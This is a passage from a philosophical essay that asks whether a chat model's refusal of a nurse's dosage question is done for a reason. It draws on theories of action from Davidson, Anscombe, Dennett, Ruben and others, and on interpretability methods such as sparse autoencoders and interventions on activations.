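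Butterfill connects the two kinds of action to two theories of what makes something an agent's reason. Suppose Ashwin buys Sarah lilies to cheer her up. This might work because she likes lilies or because she appreciates being given any flowers. On a teleological theory, Ashwin's reason depends on the function of what he does. If buying lilies has cheered people up because they liked lilies, and he buys them now because of those successes, then Sarah's liking lilies is his reason. Dretske's account of the learned state in the rat is close to this. On a mentalist theory, Ashwin's reason depends on the content of the state of mind he acts on. Philosophers usually treat these as rival theories of all action, but Butterfill thinks each is right about one of the two kinds.

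Butterfill's evidence for the unreflective kind includes an experiment with rats by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. A rat learned to press a lever for sugar solution. The experimenters then made it ill, which gave it an aversion to the solution, and kept the solution away from it. When the rat could next reach the lever, it pressed as vigorously as a rat that still liked sugar. It stopped only after some solution arrived and it shied away from it. Butterfill argues that a mere association between pressing and a now unpleasant outcome would have inhibited pressing from the start. He concludes that the rat pressed to get something it still wanted, not yet knowing that it disliked it. Rats very probably can't think about reasons as reasons, so purposive action doesn't require such thoughts. In this simplified form, the experiment is weaker support than it looks, since a rat pressing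 out of habit might also carry on at first. Butterfill allows that someone may yet explain the result in terms of associations.

He uses a case of irrationality to show that awareness of reasons sometimes matters. Tom overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger, Ayesha, though he knows that bad driving won't impress her. He is irrational because he fails by a standard he accepts, not because he is misinformed or has lost control of himself. A teleological theory identifies his reasons with the conditions under which what he does normally succeeds. Those conditions always favour doing it, so the theory can't account for a reason that he recognises and acts against. A model's refusal would be irrational in the same way if the model refused in order to prevent harm while representing refusal as useless for preventing it. If nothing in the model represents what refusing is good for, a bad refusal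 can be a mistake or a malfunction but can't be irrational.

Butterfill argues that a belief can cause an action without giving the agent's reason for it. In his example, Richard favours one of his subordinates because he wants her to think well of him and believes she is very wealthy. Richard also believes that favouritism never impresses wealthy people, but the thought of her wealth prompts him to favour her anyway. His belief that she is wealthy causes what he does, but her wealth isn't his reason. Someone who rejects the demanding view could reply that a belief gives an agent her reason whenever it causes her action in the right way, and that Richard's belief doesn't. Butterfill answers that whatever makes a way the right one is then what determines an agent's reasons. He thinks a mentalist will have to say that this is awareness of the consideration as a reason, but he allows that a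 teleologist could explain "the right way" by function. Richard's case therefore shows that something must be added to the belief, but not that it must be awareness.

On Butterfill's scheme, the nurse's refusal most naturally counts as an unreflective action, like running for the bus, if it is purposive at all. This gives the sceptic less than they wanted, because an unreflective action still has reasons for which it occurs, and H could be one of them. But the model would lack any view of its own about why it should refuse.

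### Children, dogs and tennis players

Boghossian himself raises the most obvious objection to the taking condition. Luke and Drew are playing hide-and-seek. Luke sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree, thinks Drew wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and concludes that Drew must be behind the hedge. This looks like reasoning, but Luke may have no concept of a premise, or of one belief justifying another.

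Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, concludes that the taking condition should be dropped. He imagines someone who wants a beer, believes there is a six-pack in the fridge, and heads for the kitchen. Her desire and belief fully explain why she goes. We don't have to add that she recognized that they gave her good reasons to go. In Wright's view, a child or a smart dog can likewise act on reasons without a concept of a reason. Rational agents generally conform to the principle that, if nothing overrides it, you should do what you believe will satisfy your desires, but they don't consult it as a rule. If someone routinely failed to do what certain beliefs and desires made sensible, we would have no grounds for saying she had them.

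*Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian, 2018) replies to the objection about children that taking can be *tacit*, meaning that it can guide someone without being conscious. Children use the word "so" early, and Boghossian conjectures that they grasp the idea of one thing following from another at around three or four, when they learn to distinguish appearance from reality. He does not extend this to animals. A nesting piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away, but stops doing this for a particular animal once it learns that the animal is harmless. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith counts this as reasoning because the bird's states interact on the basis of their content. Boghossian answers that the depressive's thoughts also interact on the basis of their content, but are not reasoning.

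He excludes machines more quickly because, he says, we hold their designers, builders or users responsible for their reasoning, and never the machines. This follows from his choice to study only inference for which we can hold the thinker responsible. But someone who asks which consideration moved an agent may not be interested in blame. A dog that likes both its walk and its owner's company gets up when she reaches for her coat. It seems to make sense to ask which of the two moved it, and we might find out by seeing whether it still gets up when somebody else takes it out. If that question has an answer, Davidson's distinction between the reason an agent acts on and one it merely has applies to creatures that don't take anything to be a reason. A defender of the demanding view has to say either that the question is only about causes or that dogs do take things to be reasons.

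Skilled action raises a similar difficulty. A tennis player hits a backhand because the ball has come to her left, but she has no time to consider whether this is a reason for a backhand. Boghossian thinks the example supports his view, because the player has a general intention to play a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right, and this intention controls her strokes without any reasoning in between. Similarly, someone with a new phone learns explicitly how to unlock it, and soon does so while thinking about other things. She still grasps the rule, since she tries to recall it when the phone doesn't unlock. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, still rejects the condition, arguing that it can't plausibly explain all the knowledge that people ordinarily think they gain by inference.

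If people can take something to be a reason tacitly, the demanding view is easier to defend for them, but it is also harder to exclude networks. A network can't fail the condition merely because it isn't conscious of taking anything to be a reason. The defender might reply that the phone user once followed the rule explicitly and can recover it if something goes wrong. A model may never have followed an explicit rule while learning to refuse. It can usually give a reason if asked, but experiments are needed to determine whether that reason caused its refusal.

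### A weaker taking condition

Wright also gives a regress argument, which resembles Railton's but has two branches. Suppose every inference requires a state that registers the premises as supporting the conclusion. If that state has a general content, such as "steps of this kind are acceptable", the thinker has to infer that the present step is of this kind. If its content is specific to the present step, it seems she would have to derive the state from something more general, because she can make endlessly many new inferences. Either way, every inference requires another.

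By 2018 Boghossian thought he could answer both branches. On his account, the thinker gets into the state by intuition, because it strikes her that the conclusion follows, and the state then controls what she thinks as a tennis player's intention controls her strokes. This may stop the regress, but it does so by allowing a state to guide someone in line with its content without a further state to interpret it. Defenders of the permissive view say the same about the state that carries H. The two sides now disagree about which state can do this, and the regress argument gives no way to decide between them.

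A causal theorist can therefore accept a weaker taking condition. According to *Inferential transitions*, a thinker implicitly takes one thing to support another when rules built into her cognitive architecture guide the step between them. Explicit taking also requires a disposition to endorse the step. On this view, the positive weight $a$ in the formula at the start of this section might be the model's implicit taking of H to favour refusal. But the proposal concerns steps between *discursive* representations, roughly those with a language-like structure, and a direction in a space of activations may not be one.

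A more serious worry is that this makes taking too easy, just as treating any disposition to refuse as a desire would give a model an aversion to commas. The depressive's habit might be built in too. An intermediate condition would require the link between H and refusal to depend on how H bears on the choice. Suppose the nurse adds that a patient has already swallowed a whole packet and that she needs the figure to decide on treatment. The request is as much about harm as before, but most of the harm would now come from refusing. A model with a fixed link from harm to refusal would refuse more firmly, whereas one that represents harm as counting against whichever option leads to it should become more willing to answer. Passing this test for many kinds of request would be good evidence that a model represents H as a reason, though it might instead have learned to treat the emergency as a separate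 exception.

Rejecting or weakening the taking condition doesn't by itself show that a network has reasons. The child and dog in Wright's examples have desires, which a model may lack. Wright also says he has no account of what it is to act on some reasons and not others, and he thinks nobody has explained this in naturalistic terms.

### Keshet's argument from commitment

Keshet argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) that language models cannot be morally responsible for what they produce. The first premise is that moral responsibility requires *commitment-bearing agency*, meaning that an agent's actions express commitments it can answer for. For example, someone who deliberately deceives a friend is open to blame in a way that someone who hurts a bystander during an epileptic seizure is not.

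The second premise is that this kind of agency requires intrinsic intentionality and a capacity for self-attributed action. A state has intentionality if it is about something. Its intentionality is intrinsic if the state means something to the subject who has it, and derived if outsiders supply the meaning. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people use it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but isn't mistaken. Self-attributed action requires an agent to treat what it does as its own. For example, someone who makes a promise can later recognise that she has broken it.

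According to the third premise, such agency amounts to the kind of free will that responsibility requires. For Keshet, this means that the agent's choices must be responsive to reasons, under the agent's control, and the agent's own, but they need not be undetermined.

The fourth premise is that transformers have neither intrinsic intentionality nor self-attributed action. They learn statistical relations between tokens, without access to what the tokens refer to, and then draw the next token from a probability distribution. This randomness makes their outputs vary but doesn't amount to choice. Keshet also denies that models deliberate when they write out their reasoning. Such a model may generate several solutions and select the most frequent, but it doesn't recognise them as competing reasons. The four premises together imply that these models are not morally responsible.

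This conclusion could be true even if models refuse for reasons. Luke acts for a reason when he looks behind the hedge, but nobody would hold him morally responsible for much. The argument bears on reasons mainly through Keshet's reply to compatibilists, who hold that an action can be free even if it was determined. The reply is that a free agent must still evaluate reasons and recognise them as reasons. This requirement is close to the taking condition, so the replies about children, dogs and tacit guidance apply here too.

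The support for the fourth premise is uneven. Keshet is right that sampling isn't choosing, but this matters little, because developers can have a model always output its most probable token, and it will then refuse the nurse in the same words every time. The important question is why those words were probable. Keshet also describes training as predicting the next token of existing text, with no sampling from the model itself. That fits pretraining but not the later training on ratings, which strongly shapes refusals. The statistical character of the process also can't rule out intrinsic intentionality on its own, since Keshet allows that something physical might realise such intentionality, and one could describe neurons statistically too. If Dretske is right, a learned state, unlike the thermometer's reading, can misrepresent without anyone to interpret it.

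The point about commitment is harder to answer. Keshet notes that a model may assert in one context that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. Similarly, the nurse might ask again in a new conversation and get the figure. If Ruth lent her car to the same colleague the next day, she would feel some pressure to explain what had changed. Davidson's account doesn't require someone who acts for a reason to feel that pressure, but a refusal that doesn't commit the model to anything later is a decision only in a weak sense.

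### Which belief did the work?

Keshet and Boghossian both require more than a state that carries H. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) give an older argument that casts doubt on whether such a state exists at all. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, they argue that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, then people have no beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues start from what people assume in ordinary explanations. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator, which suggests that beliefs are discrete. Beliefs also have contents, and they cause things because of those contents. Ramsey and colleagues call these assumptions *propositional modularity*. They allow one belief or desire to be active while another is idle, as Davidson's challenge requires. For example, Alice might go to her office because she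 wants to talk to her research assistant, even though she also wants to send some email from there. We assume that there is a fact about which desire caused her to go.

To show how a network could violate it, they built a very small one, Network A, with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. They trained it to judge whether 16 statements were true, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Cats have gills" (false). Each statement was encoded as a string of 16 ones and zeros. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. It also judged some new statements correctly, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

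Whenever Network A judges a statement, many weights contribute to the answer, and each of those weights helps to store many other statements. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur played a part in a particular judgement. They then trained Network B in the same way with one more statement, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, but no single one of these differences corresponded to the new belief.

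If a chat model stored everything like this, there might be no fact about whether it refused the nurse because of the possible harm or because of the drug name. This would support a stronger sceptical conclusion than the comparison with scales does, because the two weights on the scales make separate contributions. But the argument would apply equally to Ruth if her brain stored information the same way, and Ramsey and colleagues leave open whether human memory does. Some philosophers would respond that beliefs exist but are less discrete than we thought. Ramsey and colleagues object that someone could have defended the existence of phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, by saying that it was really oxygen and that the chemists had been wrong about most of its properties.

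They also consider the suggestion that a belief is a pattern of activation and not a part of the weights. They reply that beliefs last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even while thinking about something else, whereas a pattern of activation disappears when the input changes, and a network has only one at a time. Identifying the belief with a lasting *disposition* to produce the pattern doesn't work either, because the same weights underlie all such dispositions, and one can't be active while the rest are idle.

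These replies have less force for refusals. The thought that *this* request could lead to harm doesn't need to outlast the request, so it could well be a pattern of activation. A network has only one overall pattern at a time, but that pattern can be the sum of many features, so it can contain both H and L. The argument still applies to the model's standing knowledge, for instance that too much of the painkiller damages the liver, because that knowledge has to be somewhere in the weights.

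Ramsey and colleagues concede that discovering a hidden, discrete encoding would seriously undermine their argument, though in 1990 they saw no reason to expect one. Researchers can use sparse autoencoders and interventions to look for such an encoding in activations. If they find a feature that carries H and can remove it while leaving the model's other features largely unchanged, then it makes sense to ask whether H contributed to a particular refusal, and the answer could differ from one refusal to the next. How far actual features can be separated in this way is an empirical question, and superposition suggests that the answer will be a matter of degree.

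Ward and colleagues' definition of intention already required the belief that *answering* could hurt somebody, and even a cleanly separable feature for harmfulness would not amount to that belief. To show that the model represents this, researchers would have to find how it connects the harm with answering. The taking condition requires the same connection, because a model can hardly represent harm as counting against answering unless it represents the harm as a possible result of answering.

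## The view that giving a reason is not naming a cause

On both the permissive and demanding views, H is the model's reason only if something that carries H caused the refusal in the right way. Other philosophers reject this requirement. They think that when Ruth says she refused because of the late return, she is making sense of her refusal, not reporting its cause. If they are right, researchers could trace every step from the nurse's message to the apology without learning whether the model refused because of the danger. These philosophers disagree about what does settle that question, and some of their answers make it much easier than others for a model to count as having reasons.

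### Anscombe's question

In *Intention*, Anscombe picks out intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, explains the question partly through the replies that reject it. If you ask someone why he is spraying his lawn with grass killer, and he thinks it is weed killer, he might reply that he didn't know he was using grass killer. A person whose body jerks as she falls asleep can reject the question because the jerk was involuntary, even though she knows about it. Someone who replies with a mere cause, or with evidence that she will do something, hasn't given a reason for doing it. But "No particular reason" accepts the question, just as "none" answers the question of how much money you have in your pocket.

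Anscombe allows that thoughts and feelings cause some of what people do. A mental cause is what someone would mention if you asked what she saw, felt or thought that led up to the action. To give a motive is instead to interpret the action. Someone who acts out of revenge sees what happened to her as bad and her own action as doing harm in return. The late return is Ruth's reason because she sees her refusal in light of it. Remembering it may also have caused her to refuse, but for Anscombe this isn't what makes the late return her reason.

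She also uses deviant causal chains against Davidson. Whatever causal connection he specifies, she says, we could still ask whether the agent acted for the sake of the end. On her view, the reason is part of the action. If I wave to get your attention, my understanding of the waving as a way to get your attention makes it the action it is. Singh compares this to Aristotle's *formal cause*, which makes a thing the kind of thing it is, as opposed to an *efficient cause*, which brings it about. Since the reason and the action aren't separate, no causal chain between them can go wrong, though Singh notes that other philosophers have argued that a similar problem arises for formal causes.

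According to Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, this answers Davidson directly. The reason someone acts on is the one that figures in her *practical knowledge*, which is what she knows, without observing herself, about what she is doing and why. Ruth may know that her brakes are worn, but that fact is not part of how she understands what she is doing when she refuses.

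On this view, nobody can have a hidden reason. If a psychoanalyst persuades me years later that I acted out of envy, Anscombe would say that he may have found a cause but can't have found my reason. The view also rules out Davidson's poisoner, who is wrong about which of his motives led him to act. Most philosophers now find this hard to believe.

On Anscombe's account, the model had a reason for refusing the nurse only if it understood its reply as keeping a dangerous figure from someone who might misuse it, and knew this without observing itself. No present experiment tests for this. If the nurse asks why it refused, the model computes an answer from the conversation so far, including its own refusal. A different model could read the same conversation and give much the same explanation, so this looks like knowledge by observation. The comparison is a little unfair, because the first model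 can also draw on the activations that led to its refusal, which differ from the other model's. But access to the causes of a refusal isn't practical knowledge either. Someone who follows Anscombe would probably say that the model has no reason, or that we have no idea how to find out whether it does.

A related view, which goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, seems easier for a model to satisfy. In *Reasons, Causes, Desires, and Dispositions*, Severin Schroeder (2019) defends the idea that a person's reason is what she can honestly say when asked why she is doing something. He imagines buying a bicycle because he wants to go on weekend tours, while also wanting to support the local shop and to look sporty in front of the neighbours. He can't observe which of these wishes caused the purchase. If his reason were whichever wish caused it in the right way, he couldn't tell what his reason was,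 and the concept would be useless in ordinary life.

A chat model nearly always answers when asked why it refused. But Schroeder's definition requires an *honest* answer, which makes sense only if what the model says can differ from what it regards as justifying the refusal. Suppose the nurse's question is run twice, and the model mentions possible harm the first time and its developer's policy the second. Schroeder values the concept of a reason because people's reasons reveal their characters, which usually stay stable over short periods. Answers that vary with the random choice of a token reveal much less. His argument from ignorance is also weaker for networks, since researchers can intervene on a model's internal states, while he can't intervene in that way on his wish to look sporty.

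### Goals and intentions

George Wilson and Scott Sehon explain actions by their goals. On their *teleological* accounts, Ruth refused *in order to* keep her car from somebody who returns it late. Davidson could accept that sentence but, as *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism* points out, he would then analyse "in order to" as meaning that her beliefs and desires caused the refusal in the right way. Wilson and Sehon deny that this analysis is possible.

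*Teleology and Degrees of Freedom* (Sehon, 2008) describes how we identify goals without looking for causes. We look for the theory of someone that makes her as rational as possible, meaning that she does what is appropriate for achieving her goals and that the goals are of value to her. For example, Josephine is about to run out to play when her father tells her that she needs her shoes and that they are upstairs, and she goes upstairs. We say that she went to get her shoes because she would have gone to the kitchen if she had thought they were there. If she comes down with a toy and no shoes, we change our minds. Blushing isn't something Sehon does for a purpose, because even if it suited him to turn red, he would have blushed if it hadn't.

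Sehon also discusses Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said that he could do no other when he was asked in 1521 to recant his writings. Sehon thinks Luther acted freely and for a reason, because his refusal made such good sense in light of his convictions. On this view, even if a model's weights and the nurse's message made its refusal inevitable, that doesn't count against its having refused for a reason.

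To find out whether the model refused because of the danger, Sehon would ask what it would have done if answering had been safe, much as Ward and colleagues do in their test for intentions. Which features were active wouldn't matter to him. He doesn't assume that beliefs and desires correspond neatly to physical states that could be causes. So if Ramsey and colleagues are right that a network can store its beliefs without a separate part for each one, this is a problem for Davidson but not for Sehon.

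Sehon requires an agent to have a complex set of goals, which he calls "a life". We could say that a rock wants only to obey the laws of physics and never fails, but it is unclear why this would be of value to the rock. A chat model's behaviour is much more varied, but it is still unclear whether preventing harm is of value *to the model*, and Sehon's principles don't tell us how to decide. *Free Will and Action Explanation*, Metapsychology's review of his later book, objects that he does no better than other theorists at explaining why we hold people responsible but not computers.

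Alfred Mele devised a case that is harder for Sehon and resembles steering. Norm is about to climb a ladder to fetch his hat. Martians read his mind, paralyse him, and use electrical jolts to move his body up the ladder exactly as he intended. If he starts to change his mind, they let go. Sehon holds that Norm is still acting, but a review of *Free Will and Action Explanation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the Martians are doing the climbing for him. A researcher could similarly push a model's activations towards refusal while it processes the nurse's request. Ordinarily Sehon could reply that the push would have produced a refusal even if the request had been harmless, so the refusal is like a blush. But the researcher could copy the Martians and push only when the model was going to refuse anyway. What the model would have done in other relevant circumstances is then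 the same with or without the push, though the push seems to matter a great deal to whether the model refused because of the danger.

Backup reasons cause a similar problem. *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, by Fritts, offers another non-causal answer to Davidson. As Capraru explains it, someone's reason is the one without which she wouldn't have acted. Capraru replies with an example in which he goes to the supermarket for discounted avocados. He is also running out of yogurt but never thinks of it. If the discount had been cancelled, he would have checked his list, noticed the yogurt and gone anyway. So the avocados were his reason, even though he would have gone to the supermarket without the discount. Similarly, a model might refuse the nurse's question because of the danger, but it would also have refused a safe version because it asked for medical advice.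 A causalist can say that only one of these considerations caused the actual refusal. Removing the danger and checking whether the model still refuses isn't enough to show this, because simple counterfactual theories of causation have the same difficulty with backups.

Carl Ginet avoids irreducible goals by appealing to intentions. In Capraru's example, Amelie has reason to visit both Carol and Steve in Chicago but goes only for Carol. For Ginet, Carol is her reason because, as she travels, she intends by travelling to meet Carol. This intention accompanies the trip and needn't cause it. In the nurse case, the model would need to have, while it refuses, something like an intention to prevent harm *by refusing*. That is more than a feature for harmfulness, so the model's internal states matter again on Ginet's account. But suppose researchers found such a state, deleted it, and got exactly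 the same refusal through the same process. Ginet's account would still allow that the model had originally refused in order to prevent harm, which is hard to accept when the state made no difference to the refusal. Ginet might answer that his account covers only free actions. He is willing to consider a causal account of unfree ones, and a model's refusals may well be unfree.

### Dennett's intentional stance

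In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that you can predict what a chess computer will do from its physics or its program, but the easiest way is usually to assume that it wants to win and ask which move is best. To take this *intentional stance* is to treat something as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively in this way really has beliefs and desires. They are somewhat like centres of gravity, which are useful even though they are not physical parts of an object. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, cites him among philosophers who defend everyday talk of beliefs by denying that it purports to describe the inner causes of behaviour.

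The stance would be worthless if it applied to everything. You could say that a lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we already knew that. An attribution is justified only if it predicts behaviour that no simpler description predicts equally well.

Dennett also imagines Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle on Earth. They watch a stockbroker place an order and predict each twitch of his fingers. Without the intentional stance, they would miss that he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, or by phone. Similarly, someone who calculated every activation in a chat model could predict the exact words of its reply to the nurse without noticing what that reply has in common with a refusal in French to a question about explosives.

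On Dennett's view, explaining the model's refusal to answer the nurse means comparing how well different descriptions predict its replies. The model might refuse any message that contains the name of a drug, or it might refuse when an answer could lead to harm that outweighs the benefit. To test these descriptions, researchers could describe the painkiller without naming it, or say that the patient has already swallowed the packet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drug-name rule correctly predicts 130 of 200 replies and the harm description predicts 185. Then, on this view, the model refuses because of the danger, whatever researchers find in its circuits. If both predict 185, the drug-name rule is the better description because it is simpler, and there is no need to mention reasons. Findings about the circuits could still be evidence of how the model would respond to requests that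 nobody has tried.

Dennett's view is much easier for models to satisfy than Anscombe's, because it concerns how behaviour looks to an outsider who wants to predict it, while hers concerns how an action looks to the agent. A model that could never explain itself, and had no knowledge of what it was doing, might easily pass Dennett's test. He even accepts that a thermostat has very minimal beliefs, so many people will think his standard for having reasons is too low.

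Dennett's view also leaves some questions unanswered. If "harmful" and "what the raters would have marked as harmful" predict the same replies to every possible request, he would say there is no further fact about which of them the model acts on. Ned Block also objected in 1981 that a machine could hold a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. The intentional stance would predict the machine's behaviour very well, but it seems wrong to say the machine has reasons. No such table could be built, but language models raise a small part of the same problem, because a model tested only on requests like those it was trained on may do well from something close to memory.

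### Why reasons and actions fit

Ezquerro Gómez, in *Davidson, Fodor, Dennett y conexionismo/s*, asks why explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires *works*, and sides with Dennett in separating the causal explanation of behaviour from the rational one. Capraru's coincidence argument is that opponents of causalism can't explain why it works, although they have met Davidson's challenge to say which reason a person acted on. Ginet can identify the reason Amelie acted on without mentioning causes, but if her wish to see Carol has no influence on what she does, it is strange that she ends up in Chicago.

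Wilson treats it as a fundamental fact about agency that people don't try to do anything without an objective in view. Capraru replies with a story about eating a whole meringue pie, meant for dinner guests, after a bad night. The next day, after some sleep, Capraru eats sensibly again. Capraru argues that because sleep explains the return of good sense, it can't be a fundamental fact that people act rationally. According to Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, Sehon openly accepts that the success of everyday psychology is a mystery, because it can't be reduced to physical science. Stoutland thinks that many everyday explanations are causal, though not in the way explanations in physics are.

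An opponent could also say that our intentions cause our actions, and that we form them in the light of our reasons. Capraru answers that "in the light of" is a metaphor, and that the obvious way to explain it is causal. The opponent could instead say that reasons and actions match because something earlier causes both. Capraru concedes that finding such a common cause would meet the challenge, but nobody has found one in people.

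Training is an obvious candidate explanation in language models. It adjusted the weights until refusals mostly occurred on requests that raters considered dangerous, so the match is not a coincidence, even if no state that carries H ever causes a refusal. Capraru makes a similar point about biology, where natural selection explains why so many traits suit the organisms that have them. A follower of Dennett can say that the intentional stance works on chat models because training made them the kind of system it works on.

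This weakens the coincidence argument for networks but doesn't refute it. Training ended before the nurse wrote her message, so it could only have matched this refusal to this request indirectly, by producing weights that would yield a match when the request arrived. If a model reliably refuses dangerous requests it has never seen, and answers safe ones that look similar, then something about each request must make a difference to the output through the activations. In Dretske's terms, training is only the structuring cause of the refusal, which still needs a triggering cause.

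The argument can't establish that the route runs through a state that carries H. The nurse's message might produce a state that carries H and, separately, a reaction to the drug name and the phrase "what dose", with only that reaction leading to the refusal. H would then correlate with refusals without causing them, because the message causes both. For people, Capraru can fairly dismiss this suggestion as speculation until somebody finds the common cause. For a network, it is an ordinary hypothesis that researchers can test by changing the state that carries H and leaving the rest alone.

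Capraru also argues that opponents who concede that reasons cause actions, but deny that this is what makes them reasons, have to explain why their preferred mark of a reason, such as a goal or an intention, is always present when the causation is. With networks, these opponents may be able to reject the premise, because one could occur without the other. A model might have no state for harmfulness, only hundreds of small reactions to words and phrases, which training has balanced so well that together they track danger in almost any request. Dennett would say that this model refuses the nurse because of the danger, but Davidson would have to disagree, since nothing in the model that is about the danger caused the refusal.

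## Whether an outweighed consideration can be a cause

Suppose a model has separate states for the possible harm (H) and for the nurse's legitimate purpose (L), and it refuses because of the state that carries H. Davidson's account explains how H could be the reason for the refusal. It doesn't explain what role L played, because Davidson wrote about reasons in favour of what an agent does and hardly at all about reasons against it. Ruth's con-reason, her colleague's hospital visit, raises the same problem, because if reasons are causes, it should have caused something.

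The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben argued in 2009 that causalists have no good account of what outweighed reasons cause, and that causalism is therefore false even of the reasons people act on. He returned to the problem in *The Causal and Deliberative Strength of Reasons for Action* (2010).

### Ruben's argument

Ruben first points out that pro-reasons and con-reasons are the same kind of thing. The hospital visit is a con-reason only because Ruth refused to lend the car. If the visit had mattered more to her, she would have lent it, and the visit would have been her pro-reason. So if having a pro-reason is a state or event that can cause things, having a con-reason must be one too. Being outweighed can't turn a reason into the kind of thing that is unable to cause anything, just as no circumstances could make a number able to cause something.

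The con-reason must therefore have caused something. It didn't cause the action it favours, because Ruth never lent the car. It might have affected how she refused. Perhaps she would have refused sooner if she hadn't known about the hospital. Ruben accepts that this sometimes happens, but thinks that in the vast majority of cases the agent would have acted exactly the same way without the con-reason. We can stipulate that Ruth's refusal is one of those cases.

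The con-reason may instead have caused something else, such as later regret or an event in Ruth's brain that she knows nothing about. There would then be two causal chains, one from the late return to the refusal and another from the visit to the regret. Ruben notes that this might not capture how the two reasons bear on the same choice, since causing regret is not what makes the visit a reason against refusing. He also thinks that appealing to brain events concedes a lot, because causalists had hoped to treat reasons as causes while still understanding reasons and actions in their own terms.

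His main objection concerns a con-reason that grows stronger. Davidson thought it natural for a causalist to expect "the strongest reasons" to be the strongest causes too. Ruben takes this to mean that the stronger reason is causally sufficient for the action it favours and the weaker one is not, except in cases of weakness of will. Suppose the colleague's mother gets much worse and may not survive the weekend. Ruth minds the late return as much as before, but the visit now matters more to her, and she hands over the keys.

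This isn't puzzling as deliberation. But the late return was strong enough to cause a refusal before, and it is just as strong now, so Ruben thinks it should still cause one. The visit is now strong enough to cause her to lend the car. Either the two causes should make her do both, which is impossible, or they should cancel out and leave her stuck, like Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally attractive piles of hay. Ruben's diagnosis is that deliberation depends on the relative strength of reasons, whereas causation isn't comparative, because one thing either causes another or doesn't.

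A causalist could say that the visit now blocks the late return from having its usual effect. Ruben replies that this misdescribes Ruth. People whose reasons are blocked feel thwarted, as she would if she had decided to refuse and then found that her husband had already handed over the keys. But when she lends the car because the visit matters more, she doesn't feel thwarted, since she is doing what she most wants to do.

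Ruben concludes that at least some con-reasons are not causes, and that pro-reasons aren't causes either, since they are the same kind of thing.

The weakest step is the inference from "the same strength" to "the same effects". Ruben himself says that reasons cause actions only when many background conditions are present. In Ruth's original refusal, one such condition was that nothing more important favoured lending the car. A push that moves a trolley on level ground may fail to move it uphill, but pushes are still causes. Although nothing can be *more of a cause* than something else, one push can be harder than another, and that difference can affect what happens.

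The argument about feeling thwarted isn't decisive either. Ruth would feel thwarted if something blocked her from acting after she had decided. But a causalist can say that the block occurs earlier, among the causes of the decision, and is part of her making up her mind.

### Payton's reply

Payton (2014), in *Con-Reasons and the Causal Theory of Action*, defends causalism, but he first argues that both causalists and their opponents need con-reasons, an agent's reasons against what he does, to explain action. In his example, he is deciding whether to keep working on his paper or take a nap, and he keeps working. Citing only his reasons to work would suggest that he had ignored his reasons to nap, which would have been irrational. So a complete explanation that shows his choice to be rational has to include his reasons to nap.

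Someone might object that what he did depended only on his reasons to work, because he would still have worked without his reasons to nap but would have done something else without his reasons to work. Payton answers that this tests only whether a reason is present, and reasons also have strengths. If his reasons to nap had been somewhat stronger and his reasons to work somewhat weaker, he would probably have stopped working. Payton adds that comparing strengths may have limits as a test. If the strengths could have been different only in a drastically different world, the fact that he would have napped in that world may not help to explain what he did in this one.

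He then rejects the assumption that the strongest reasons are the strongest causes. It doesn't follow from the claim that reasons are causes, just as the tidiest bachelor need not be the tidiest man, even though all bachelors are men. The inference about reasons is even worse, because it involves two kinds of strength. *Deliberative* strength is how much the agent takes a reason to count for an action, and *causal* strength is how strongly the reason moves her.

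Payton also disputes where the assumption comes from. Philosophers usually trace it to Davidson's essay on weakness of will, which starts from two principles. The first is that someone who judges one action better than another wants to do it more. The second is that if she wants to do it more and thinks she is free to do either, she will do it if she intentionally does either one. Neither principle mentions causes. Payton thinks Davidson got them from the old idea that people always act in the light of some apparent good, which one can accept or reject regardless of one's view of causalism. Payton says he hasn't shown that the assumption is false, only that a causalist can give it up. A causalist who does so no longer has to say that the late return was sufficient for Ruth's refusal, and can say that it may have been one contribution among several.

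Payton also argues against the cases in which a con-reason motivates an agent but makes no difference to what she does. In Ruben's example, an ass considers both piles of hay but is so determined to reach the better one that it would have gone there at the same moment and in the same way even if the other pile hadn't existed. According to causalism, reasons motivate actions *by* causing them, so the mere possibility of such cases would refute it. Payton objects that assuming they are possible begs the question.

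He also gives an independent argument that the ass is not a case of a reason motivating without causing. If the ass really deliberated about the worse pile, that would have taken time, so it would have set off earlier if the pile hadn't been there. If it saw at a glance which pile was better, it is unclear how the worse pile helps explain what it did. The best answer is that the ass would have behaved differently if the worse pile had been more attractive, but this is also good evidence that the pile's attractiveness was causally relevant.

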